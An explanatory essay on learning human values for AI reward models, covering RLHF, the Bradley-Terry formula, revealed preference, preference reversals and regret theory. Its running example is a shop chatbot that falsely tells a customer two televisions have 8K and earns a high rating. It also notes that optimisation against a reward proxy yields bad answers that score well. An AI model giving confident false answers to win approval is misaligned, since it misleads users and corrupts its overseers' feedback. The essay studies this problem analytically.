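# Learning human values from regret and reactions to outcomes

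## Reward models, pairwise choices and reactions to outcomes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for assistants such as ChatGPT because nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones across everything people ask. People usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and acting on it can change their judgement.

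In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) include a dialogue in which a language model plays a customer who needs a television with 8K, a very high picture resolution. The customer asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets will do, and the chatbot names two, although none of the three has 8K. A real customer might like the clear answer, give the chat five stars and buy one of the two sets. After finding at home that it can't show an 8K picture, she would want to lower her rating to one star, but the original rating would already be in the training data. As far as Liang and colleagues know, developers of advice chatbots train on users' first reactions to the advice and never collect their reactions to the outcome.

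### From two answers to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. It starts with a language model that developers have already trained to answer questions rather than just continue the text. The model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person, often a paid annotator with detailed instructions, makes a pairwise choice by marking the better one. Some interfaces offer an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training.

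From a large set of such pairs, the developers build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer with a single number. Usually they copy the question-answering model, add a small layer, and adjust the result until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher than the other. In the further training, the assistant generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm alters the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developers also penalise drift from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for quality and strong enough optimisation will produce bad answers that score well.

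There are variants. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs, and many let other AI models do part of the judging. RLHF has also become one stage of training among several: in mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, developers reward correctness itself. (A model that predicts whether a solution is correct goes by the name "outcome reward model", which has nothing to do with people's reactions to outcomes.)

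The recipe ignores what the reader does after getting an answer, which matters in the shopper's case. Lambert illustrates ordinary reinforcement learning with a thermostat that switches on a heater and is rewarded according to the temperature the room reaches. In standard RLHF, the episode ends with the answer, and only the text is scored.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Training a reward model requires some link between scores and choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

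P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A, the confident false reply about the televisions, has a score of 2, and B, an honest reply that none of them has 8K, has a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 0.73, which means that about 73 people in 100 are expected to prefer the false reply. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap counts.

Training reverses the calculation, going from choices to scores. If 73 of 100 shoppers prefer the false reply, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. With a gap of 1, a shopper who picks the false reply adds 0.31 and one who picks the honest reply adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence*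 (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it is also the binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for inferring utility from choices.

The formula assumes that a person assigns each answer a single number and usually picks the answer with the higher one, making random mistakes more often when the numbers are close. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, under this model, preferences are never circular, a single score captures everything that matters, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who makes it.

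People's choices violate these assumptions. Someone may prefer television A to B for its picture, B to C for its price, and C to A for its size, and no set of scores for the three televisions can reproduce those choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists both such cycles and differences between annotators as violations. If half of the annotators always want short answers and half always want long ones, the fitted difference in score between short and long answers is zero, as it would be if nobody cared about length. The same survey cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal such hidden groups, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. The pooled score therefore depends on whom the developers asked and how they combined the replies, so it is not a neutral measure of "human preference". In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*,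 Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write that practitioners presume, without much theoretical backing, that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values. They put the agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75% in studies from 2020 to 2022.

The problem in the television example is mistakes that many people share, which don't average out over many choices as random ones do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most annotators do this, the fitting procedure can't distinguish their error from a real preference, and the score counts confidence as quality. Collecting ten times as many choices would make the score more precise without correcting the error.

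### Two kinds of utility and three meanings of regret

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choice, and researchers infer it from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in the eighteenth century.

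Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

Economists had two standard reasons for working with choices alone. They argued that nobody can observe a feeling, and that a rational person will already have chosen whatever feels best, so the choice holds all the information anyone needs. Kahneman and colleagues reply to the first point that reports of the pleasure of a sugar solution, or the pain of a shock, vary with the stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. The toaster example is the reply to the second. This is a good case against relying on choices alone, but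 a weaker one for replacing them with feelings. Kahneman and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they say experienced utility is the right measure only where a separate value judgement has made it one.

In these terms, a Bradley-Terry reward model estimates the decision utility of an answer rather than of the television itself. What the buyer says a month later is closer to experienced utility, but it is a retrospective judgment, which Kahneman and colleagues call remembered utility, and it may not match what she experienced while watching.

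"Regret" causes more confusion, because researchers in different fields use the word for different things. In psychology, *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) defines it as a negative emotion that people feel when they realise or imagine that they would now be better off had they acted differently. For example, if a courier drops a television, the buyer is disappointed or furious, but she feels regret only if she thinks she should have fetched it herself.

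Theories of choice treat regret as a term in a calculation. David Bell's 1982 paper *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* explored the idea that people will give up some money to avoid learning later that another option would have been better. In *Regret in Games* (2026), Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin measure regret as the gap between what a player gets and what he believes he would have got by choosing differently. Regret therefore depends on the player's beliefs, even when they are false. A buyer who thinks that one of the televisions she turned down had 8K has more to regret than a buyer who learns that none of them did, even if the first buyer is wrong.

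In machine learning, regret is the value of the best available behaviour minus the value of the actual behaviour, regardless of what anyone feels. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that lacks the required feature as −1 and buying nothing as 0. No set in the shop had 8K, so the best choice was to buy nothing, and the purchase has a regret of 0 − (−1) = 1, even if the buyer never notices that 8K is missing. Conversely, someone may buy an excellent television, get the one unit in a thousand with a faulty panel, and bitterly wish she had bought another brand. Machine-learning regret compares expected values, so hers is zero if her choice was the best one given the odds.

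### How the two signals differ

Pairwise choices and outcome reactions differ most plainly in timing. Foresight feedback comes before the evaluator learns the outcome, so it depends on her expectations, which the answer she is judging has helped to form. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1, and the chatbot's false reply leaves her 95% sure the set has 8K. Her expected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. After an honest reply she would have bought nothing, which has a value of 0. The false reply therefore looks better by 0.90 before the purchase, but turns out worse by 1 when the set lacks 8K. Hindsight feedback, which she gives after learning the outcome, would reverse the label. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this reversal, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they judge the advice.

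The form of the judgement usually differs too. An annotator compares two answers, while a buyer judges the one television she has. But either form can be used early or late. Many chat services ask for a thumbs up or down on a single answer straight away, and an evaluator could compare two purchases after seeing how both turned out. A comparison needs no common scale, which is a large part of its appeal, but it doesn't show whether either answer was any good. As Lambert notes, both answers in a pair can be wrong and the better one is still chosen. A single rating does show whether the buyer was satisfied, though two equally satisfied buyers may give different numbers of stars. The buyer also has to imagine what the other television would have been like.

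Outcomes also differ in how they come about. The shopper's television is a realised outcome, one that followed from her own decision. People who pay for a high-end set probably care more about picture quality than people who don't, so their reactions are a poor guide to how everyone else would react. This distortion is called selection. A shop that gave televisions away by lot would produce randomised outcomes and avoid selection, because winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance. But a winner who dislikes her set cannot regret choosing it, and some researchers may want to measure that regret. A simulated outcome, which a model generates and displays, doesn't leave anyone with a bad television, but the evaluator is reacting only to a description of the outcome.

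In practice these differences tend to occur together. A developer who switches from on-the-spot comparisons to buyers' later ratings changes the timing, form and origin of the signal at once. If the assistant improves, the developer can't tell from that alone which change helped.

When a person makes a choice, she predicts how her options will turn out, picks one, and later reacts to the outcome. Either the choice or the reaction can be recorded and turned into a score for training an assistant. Pairwise choices are made before the outcome is known, so any errors in her predictions go into the data. Her reactions to outcomes avoid some of those errors, but they are also affected by luck, mood and faulty memory. The question is whether a reward model would capture people's values better or worse if it learned from their reactions to outcomes they had lived through, received by chance or seen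 in simulation.

What choices and reactions reveal about a person's values depends on what "values" means. In reinforcement learning, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is a moral or ethical principle. Lambert complains that papers on RLHF use both senses without always distinguishing them. Applied to people, the word can mean what they choose, what they feel, or what they endorse on reflection. These often agree, but a man might buy an enormous television, enjoy it every evening, and still wish he were the sort of person who spent his evenings some other way. His choice and his feelings favour the television, but his considered view goes against it. Lambert mentions a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences. Neither a satisfaction rating nor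 a record of the purchase would reveal the man's reservation. A report of regret might, because regret involves a judgement that one should have chosen otherwise as well as a feeling.

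## When a choice shows what a person values

Economists were inferring what people want from their choices long before reward models existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without making claims about their feelings. The economist observes a person's budget, the prices she faces and what she buys. If she buys one basket of goods, A, when she could have afforded another, B, she has revealed a preference for A over B. Samuelson added the condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, that she must then never reveal a preference for B over A.

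Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. She could have had 4 apples and 2 pears for $8, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more pears. In the second week the prices swap. If she now spends her $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears, she violates the axiom, because she could have bought last week's basket for $8. If she buys 2 apples and 6 pears instead, there is no conflict, because that basket would have cost $14 in the first week and she couldn't have chosen it then.

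If her purchases never conflict, either directly or through a longer chain of baskets, an economist can construct a utility function that she behaves as if she were maximising. The function ranks baskets and helps predict what she will buy at new prices, but it doesn't show how much she prefers one basket to another. If her purchases do conflict, the economist knows only that no single fixed ranking explains them. She may have made a mistake, her tastes may have changed, or she may have been buying apples for a guest.

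The Bradley-Terry formula is more forgiving, because it treats conflicting choices as random error and still produces a score.

### Consistent choices that go against a person's interests

The weak axiom requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but not with the facts. In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. When a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, they see no reason to second-guess her. They are less willing to trust the choice of a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average mistakenly describe their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who believes this could buy the same shares every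 year until she retires without violating the axiom, and her purchases would look the same as those of someone who understood the risk and enjoyed it.

Beshears and colleagues name five conditions that make a gap between what people choose and what they value more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and benefits and drawbacks that come at different times. Most of their evidence comes from American retirement plans.

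Passive choices can depend heavily on the default. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the plan, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan at the same point. The employees' interests are unlikely to have changed that much with the default.

Complexity has similar but smaller effects. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on a plan's menu. When two firms offered employees a single ready-made combination of savings rate and funds, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, although every old option was still available. Choices about the distant future are also complex because they depend on forecasts. A low savings rate alone doesn't show whether a household cares little about the future or cares a great deal but underestimates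 its health care costs.

People often learn from bad results. After paying a late fee, for example, they may learn to return rented videos on time. But they can't learn the right savings rate this way, because they usually retire only once. They also learn little from other people's experience. After bankruptcies at Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing wiped out employees' holdings of company stock, workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers. Marketing can also lead people to keep making bad choices. Funds that track the same index of 500 large American companies charge fees that differ about tenfold, and differences in service don't explain the range.

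A person's preference can change as a task gets closer. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. Ahead of time, she halves both and gets −2 + 3 = 1, so she plans to do the task. When it is time to start, the effort counts in full, so she gets −4 + 3 = −1 and puts it off. She now has two conflicting sets of revealed preferences, and her choices alone don't show which one represents her interests.

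The shopper who asked a chatbot about 8K televisions meets several of these conditions. She relied on the seller's own assistant for information about a technical feature, and the consequences of a bad answer came later. An annotator who judges the same conversation has even less experience of the result, because she doesn't receive a television.

One remedy that Beshears and colleagues discuss is to build the mistakes into the model. The economist writes down a theory of behaviour that includes both tastes and biases, estimates all of its parameters from data, and then applies axioms that specify which parameters count as the person's interests. For example, the economist might respect the person's attitude to risk and disregard her impatience. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the economist still has to choose the axioms, because the data only provide estimates of the parameters.

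### Keeping choice as the standard

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) treat choices as a guide to welfare, whatever thoughts or feelings produced them, and prefer not to look for underlying interests. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. They call this relation unambiguous choice.

The rule depends on separating the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that an outside planner considers irrelevant to its merits, such as which option is the default or when the person decides. If her choice changes with an ancillary condition, the rule does not rank the options.

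In a well-known experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug and then asked about selling it, valued it at a median of $7.12. Suppose one person would give the lower value when choosing and the higher one when selling. She prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug in both cases, so those rankings are unambiguous. Between the mug and $5, she would take the money when choosing but keep the mug when selling, so the rule doesn't rank them.

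Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, their relation never ranks options in a circle, and that no other criterion ranks more options without overruling some choice. However, the relation leaves options unranked when choices between them conflict, and they concede that conflicts might be so common across all conceivable situations that choice would be nearly useless as a guide. They therefore allow an analyst to discard suspect choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. The purchase of a television because of a false reply would be an obvious candidate. Developers could likewise drop comparisons from training data when annotators could not check the facts.

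It is harder to tell what a person values when they pick x over y on the day but would have picked y over x the day before. One analyst might discard the later choice because temptation distorted it, while another might discard the earlier one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", so they keep both choices and accept the ambiguity. Developers of a reward model can't leave the matter open in the same way, because the model has to give each answer a score.

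### Whether a true preference lies underneath

Many behavioural economists go further than discarding mistaken choices and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the error. In one proposal, a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The physician can fit a model to these answers in which the patient overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, remove those distortions, and follow the preferences that remain.

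Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be no coherent preference to recover. In their view, the method treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists have studied the faults in detail, but they have never explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

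Infante and colleagues discuss a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone chooses is no reason to want a different snack a week later, so the pattern looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether choosing an apple or choosing a Mars bar is the mistake. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory holding all published information, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently. Perfect reasoning wouldn't make the displayed cake less tempting, so SuperReasoner might be influenced by the display too. If he is, removing Joe's errors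 would not reveal a single true preference.

The article *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can ask which coherent set of preferences fits a person best without assuming that a flawless reasoner inside her produced it. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology. The structural account seems less helpful in the snack example, since a preference for apples and a preference for Mars bars are equally coherent.

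Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has made an error, because everybody would rather pay less for the same thing. The 8K television is a similar case, because the shopper stated what she needed and whether a set has it is a matter of fact. Someone who prefers a friendly answer to a blunt one is more like the worker with the snack, and it would be rash to correct that choice on the grounds that the person has a truer preference. Asking people how happy they are wouldn't help either, because, as Infante and colleagues point out, those judgements also vary with whatever happens to have their attention.

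### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

The household with low savings left an economist with two unknowns, its concern for the future and its forecast of health costs, and only one observation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her policy π, the action she takes in each situation, where

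π = p(R)

Even an observer who knows the policy π perfectly can't infer the reward function R from it alone. Any reward function is consistent with π if it is paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and find that absurd explanations of a person's behavior are among the simplest. One is that the person has no goals and just acts as she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.

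Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. Let −p be the planner that treats any goal as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and is fairly good at achieving it behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and is systematically bad at achieving it. The second explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so preferring simpler explanations does almost nothing to exclude it. An AI system that tried to serve this person without further assumptions could do great harm. Whatever it did, some reward function compatible with her behaviour would give it at least half the largest possible regret, in the machine-learning sense.

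Armstrong and Mindermann give a less bizarre example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, based on the odds. Or she may want to attract Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and call to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

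Anyone who knew Alice could probably find out which motive she had, for instance by watching how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who interpret one another this way already rely on assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since people's judgements of one another often agree. Looking inside Alice's decision process might also help, because a calculation based on the cards would suggest one motive and an assessment of Bob's manner would suggest the other. But the observer would still have to decide what the parts of that process mean.

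The mirror-image result has a two-line proof, but other parts of the argument are less secure. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and the claim that the correct explanation is complicated is a conjecture with informal support. The result shows that more data of the same kind won't remove the need for an assumption about how people make mistakes, but it is no reason to give up on learning from behaviour.

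The Bradley-Terry formula contains such an assumption. It treats people as erring only at random, which Armstrong and Mindermann call noisy rationality. The better option must then be the more popular one, which rules out the mirror image. The assumption also rules out any mistake that most people make, which is why the false reply about televisions could earn a high score. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar error in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products.

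The theorem also applies to reactions to outcomes, since a complaint is behaviour too. A one-star rating from the owner of a television without 8K could in principle come from someone who is delighted with it and always reports the opposite. The complaint is evidence only if we also assume that people who know how things turned out are usually better judges of their own interests than people who don't. That assumption is reasonable for a missing feature, but more doubtful when luck decided the outcome, or when a person knowingly gave up some happiness for something she cared about more.

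### Options seen together and options seen alone

A pairwise choice has another peculiarity, which would remain even if everyone had the facts right. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and looking for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all of them named the most they would pay. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on rationality, gives the averages:

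| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Students who saw a single dictionary judged it mainly by its cover, because few of them knew whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw both dictionaries could see that B had twice as many entries, so the cover mattered less. The $4 gap between the groups who saw one dictionary is weak evidence by itself, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The reversal as a whole is far stronger evidence, since it would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

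Hsee tested the explanation with 202 students and two CD players. One player had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). When students saw the players together, they would pay more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204). When they saw only one player, they would pay more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. With this information, students would pay more for the player with better sound whether they saw the two together or separately.

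Pairwise labels come from joint evaluation, in which a person compares answers side by side, but someone who later asks the chatbot for help usually gets one answer, follows it and experiences only its result. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) makes the same point with the example of a piano buyer who compares many models in the shop and then has only one piano at home.

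The comparison is arguably better informed. In another of Hsee's experiments, students who each saw only one set of dinnerware would pay more for 24 intact pieces than for a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. This was a mistake, because a buyer could throw the broken pieces away, and students who saw both sets didn't make it. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The clearest difference was whether they had considered alternatives, although people may remember a failed decision as more careless than it was. Comparison can also help people spot errors in chatbot replies. An annotator who reads only the false reply about televisions may suspect nothing, but if she also reads a reply saying that none of the three has 8K, she knows that one of the replies must be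 wrong.

The case for judging options one at a time is that comparison can magnify differences that nobody will notice later. Hsee and colleagues imagine a customer choosing between two equally priced pairs of loudspeakers, one handsome and the other ugly but with slightly better sound. In the shop, she can switch between them, hear the difference and buy the ugly pair. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with, but she sees the speakers every day. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people comparing options therefore mispredict how they will feel when they have just one. The evidence for this is less settled than the dictionary result might suggest. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments and reproduced the findings of the first. However, FORRT's *Distinction Bias*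 page, part of a catalogue of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

People's preferences can change with how options are presented, without either preference being mistaken. In a study of a dispute between neighbours, 75% of participants who saw two settlements together found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When participants rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. People notice the extra $100 when they compare the settlements, but they focus on the unfairness when they see the unequal one alone. More information wouldn't settle whether the money or the fairness should count for more.

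Hsee and colleagues conclude that comparing options suits someone who wants the one with the most objective value, while judging each option separately may suit someone who wants to enjoy what she ends up with. By that standard, pairwise labels look well suited to assessing accuracy and completeness, which people often can't judge without a second answer for comparison. They look less suited to assessing tone or small differences in polish, because an annotator may reward improvements whose absence no user would have noticed.

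The dictionaries also show how easily someone could misread a change in people's judgments over time. Suppose a developer first collects side-by-side choices, in which B wins, and a month later asks owners to rate the one dictionary they have. If A now scores higher, that doesn't show that experience taught people the value of an intact cover, because Hsee's students produced the same reversal without owning either dictionary. To find out what experience added, the developer would also need ratings of single dictionaries from before anyone took them home.

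## How anticipated regret changes choices

A person choosing between uncertain options may imagine learning later how each one turned out. If she expects to regret missing something better, she may choose differently to avoid that feeling. In 1982, David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* and separate work by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed this idea into regret theory. The theory allows for patterns of choice that can't be reproduced by giving each option a fixed score and picking the highest.

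### Comparing options state by state

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, gives each option its own score. It multiplies the utility of each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results. In regret theory, options have no separate scores. The person considers each possible state of the world, such as each face of a die, and compares what the two options would pay in that state. If A pays a_s in state s, B pays b_s, and the state has probability p_s, she chooses A over B when

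Σ p_s ψ(a_s, b_s) > 0

The function ψ (the Greek letter psi) measures the net advantage of having chosen A rather than B if state s occurs. As Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, explain, it rises as A's payoff rises, and it is skew-symmetric:

ψ(a, b) = −ψ(b, a)

In other words, whatever counts in favour of A in a given state counts equally against B, and two equal payoffs give zero.

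The theory's distinctive predictions come from regret aversion, the assumption that one large difference weighs more than the smaller differences that make it up. If a > b > c, then ψ(a, c) > ψ(a, b) + ψ(b, c). For example, missing out on $20 is more than twice as bad as missing out on $10. Without this assumption, ψ(a, b) could be u(a) − u(b), the difference between two utilities. The sum would then split into the expected utility of A minus the expected utility of B, and regret theory would reduce to the standard theory.

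Suppose a die decides what three bets pay, in dollars:

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bet B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bet C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let ψ be the square of the difference, with a minus sign when the first payoff is the smaller one. The three comparisons are then:

A against B: (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3

B against C: (−1 + 4 − 1)/3 = 2/3

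C against A: (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2/3

She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, although every bet pays $0, $1 or $2 with equal probability. B pays $1 more than A on four faces of the die and $2 less on the other two. The average difference is zero, but a $2 shortfall weighs four times as much as a $1 gain.

The cycle depends on which payoffs occur together. If a separate die decided each bet, A and B would beat each other by $2 equally often, and likewise by $1. The terms would cancel, and she would be indifferent between all three bets.

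As with the circular choices between televisions, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this cycle. Suppose 90 of every 100 people choose in the way just described, and developers collect the same number of choices for each pair. Going round the circle, the gaps between the scores must add up to zero:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Widening one gap between scores in the right direction therefore moves another the wrong way. The training penalty is a convex function of the gap, so the second change always raises the penalty more than the first lowers it, and the total penalty is lowest when all three scores are equal. The fitted model then predicts an even split in every pair, although people split 90 to 10. Its average penalty is 0.69 per choice, compared with 0.33 for a model that predicted the true proportions.

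Equal scores also depend on having the same number of comparisons for each pair. If developers collected ten times as many choices between A and B as between the other pairs, the best-fitting scores would put A first, C second and B last. That ranking gets two of the three pairs backwards, and the developers could not tell from the scores that their sampling had produced it.

### Expecting to learn what the other option would have paid

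A person usually can't regret missing a prize if she never finds out that she missed it. Suppose a woman can take $40 or bet on a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. If she takes the $40, nobody tosses the coin, so she never finds out whether she would have won.

Some versions of regret theory add a separate regret term to the value of the payoff. Suppose a woman can take $40 or bet on a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. For illustration, let each dollar be worth one point, and subtract 0.02 times the square of the shortfall in dollars whenever she learns that she could have had more. If she bets and loses, she has missed $40, so we subtract 0.02 × 40² = 32 points. The bet is therefore worth ½ × 100 + ½ × (0 − 32) = 34 points. If she takes the $40, she never learns how the coin would have landed, so nothing is subtracted and the $40 is worth 40 points. She therefore takes the money.

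Now suppose she will see the coin tossed whichever option she chooses. If she takes the $40, she has a 50% chance of learning that she missed another $60, and regret would then subtract 72 points. The sure money is now worth 40 − ½ × 72 = 4 points, while the bet is still worth 34, so she bets, even though the payoffs and odds haven't changed. Regret aversion can therefore make people take more risk as well as less.

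In *Consequences of regret aversion*, Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) tested this prediction with pairs of gambles, one riskier than the other. Participants always expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose, and the researchers varied whether they would also learn the result of the one they rejected. People tended to choose the gamble that would keep them from finding out that the other had done better. More of them took the risky gamble when they would learn its result either way.

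In *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (1997), Zeelenberg and Beattie went beyond gambles, with one experiment on investments and another on the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. A proposer who will later learn the lowest offer the other player would have accepted may find out that she gave away too much. She can reduce that risk by offering less, but a lower offer is more likely to be rejected. In these experiments, as with gambles, expecting to learn about forgone outcomes changed people's decisions and could make them take more risk. A third experiment found that actual feedback about forgone outcomes affected both the regret people felt and their next decisions.

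Auctions offer another test. Suppose a bidder values an item at $50, bids $30 and loses. If she learns that the winning bid was $35, she knows a bid just above that would have earned her almost $15. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay ran sealed-bid auctions in which the winner paid her own bid, and varied what bidders expected to learn afterward. Average bids changed with the expected feedback.

Curiosity is not a convincing alternative explanation for the results with gambles. Curious people would choose a risky gamble more often when that was the only way to learn its result, but participants in the experiments chose it more often when they would learn the result either way.

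However, regret aversion doesn't explain attitudes to risk in general. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) predicted that regret-averse people would seek risk when the probability of a gain was low and avoid it when the probability was high, and that feedback about the option they didn't choose would strengthen both tendencies. Most participants were regret-averse, but their attitudes to risk did not follow this pattern.

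### How much extra weight large differences get

Bleichrodt and colleagues set out to measure the functions in regret theory without assuming their shape. They used the version in which

ψ(a, b) = Q(u(a) − u(b))

where u is the utility of money and Q turns a difference in utility into its weight in the decision. If Q is a straight line, there is no regret aversion. If it curves upward, large differences get extra weight.

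The participants were 55 students in Barcelona, who each received €15. Six of them, picked at random, also played one of their choices for real money. The first step was to find sums of money that were equally far apart in utility for each student. In one of two versions, a student chose between a bet that paid €20 or €17 with equal probability and a bet that paid €x or €13. A computer varied x until the student was indifferent between the two bets. The average x was €28.50, so for the typical student, raising one payoff from €20 to €28.50 made up for lowering the other from €17 to €13.

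The computer then replaced the €20 with the student's answer and repeated the procedure, which gave an average of €36.60. Both increases made up for the same loss, so they must be equal steps in utility, whatever the shape of Q. After five steps the average was €61.30. Each step was between €7.90 and €8.50, so utility was nearly linear over this range.

Next, the researchers used these steps as a unit of measurement. They offered students two bets. One was better by a single step with probability p, and the other was better by an adjustable amount with probability 1 − p. When p is 3/4, a student who is indifferent between the bets must give the adjustable difference three times the weight of a single step. With no regret aversion, that difference would be three steps. The average difference was about 1.7 steps in one version of the experiment and 2.0 in the other.

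Fitting Q as a power of the difference gave exponents of 1.89 and 1.73. An exponent of 1 would mean no regret aversion, and the die example used an exponent of 2. Either measured exponent would also produce the cycle if utility is linear, because the cycle only requires a difference of 2 to outweigh two differences of 1.

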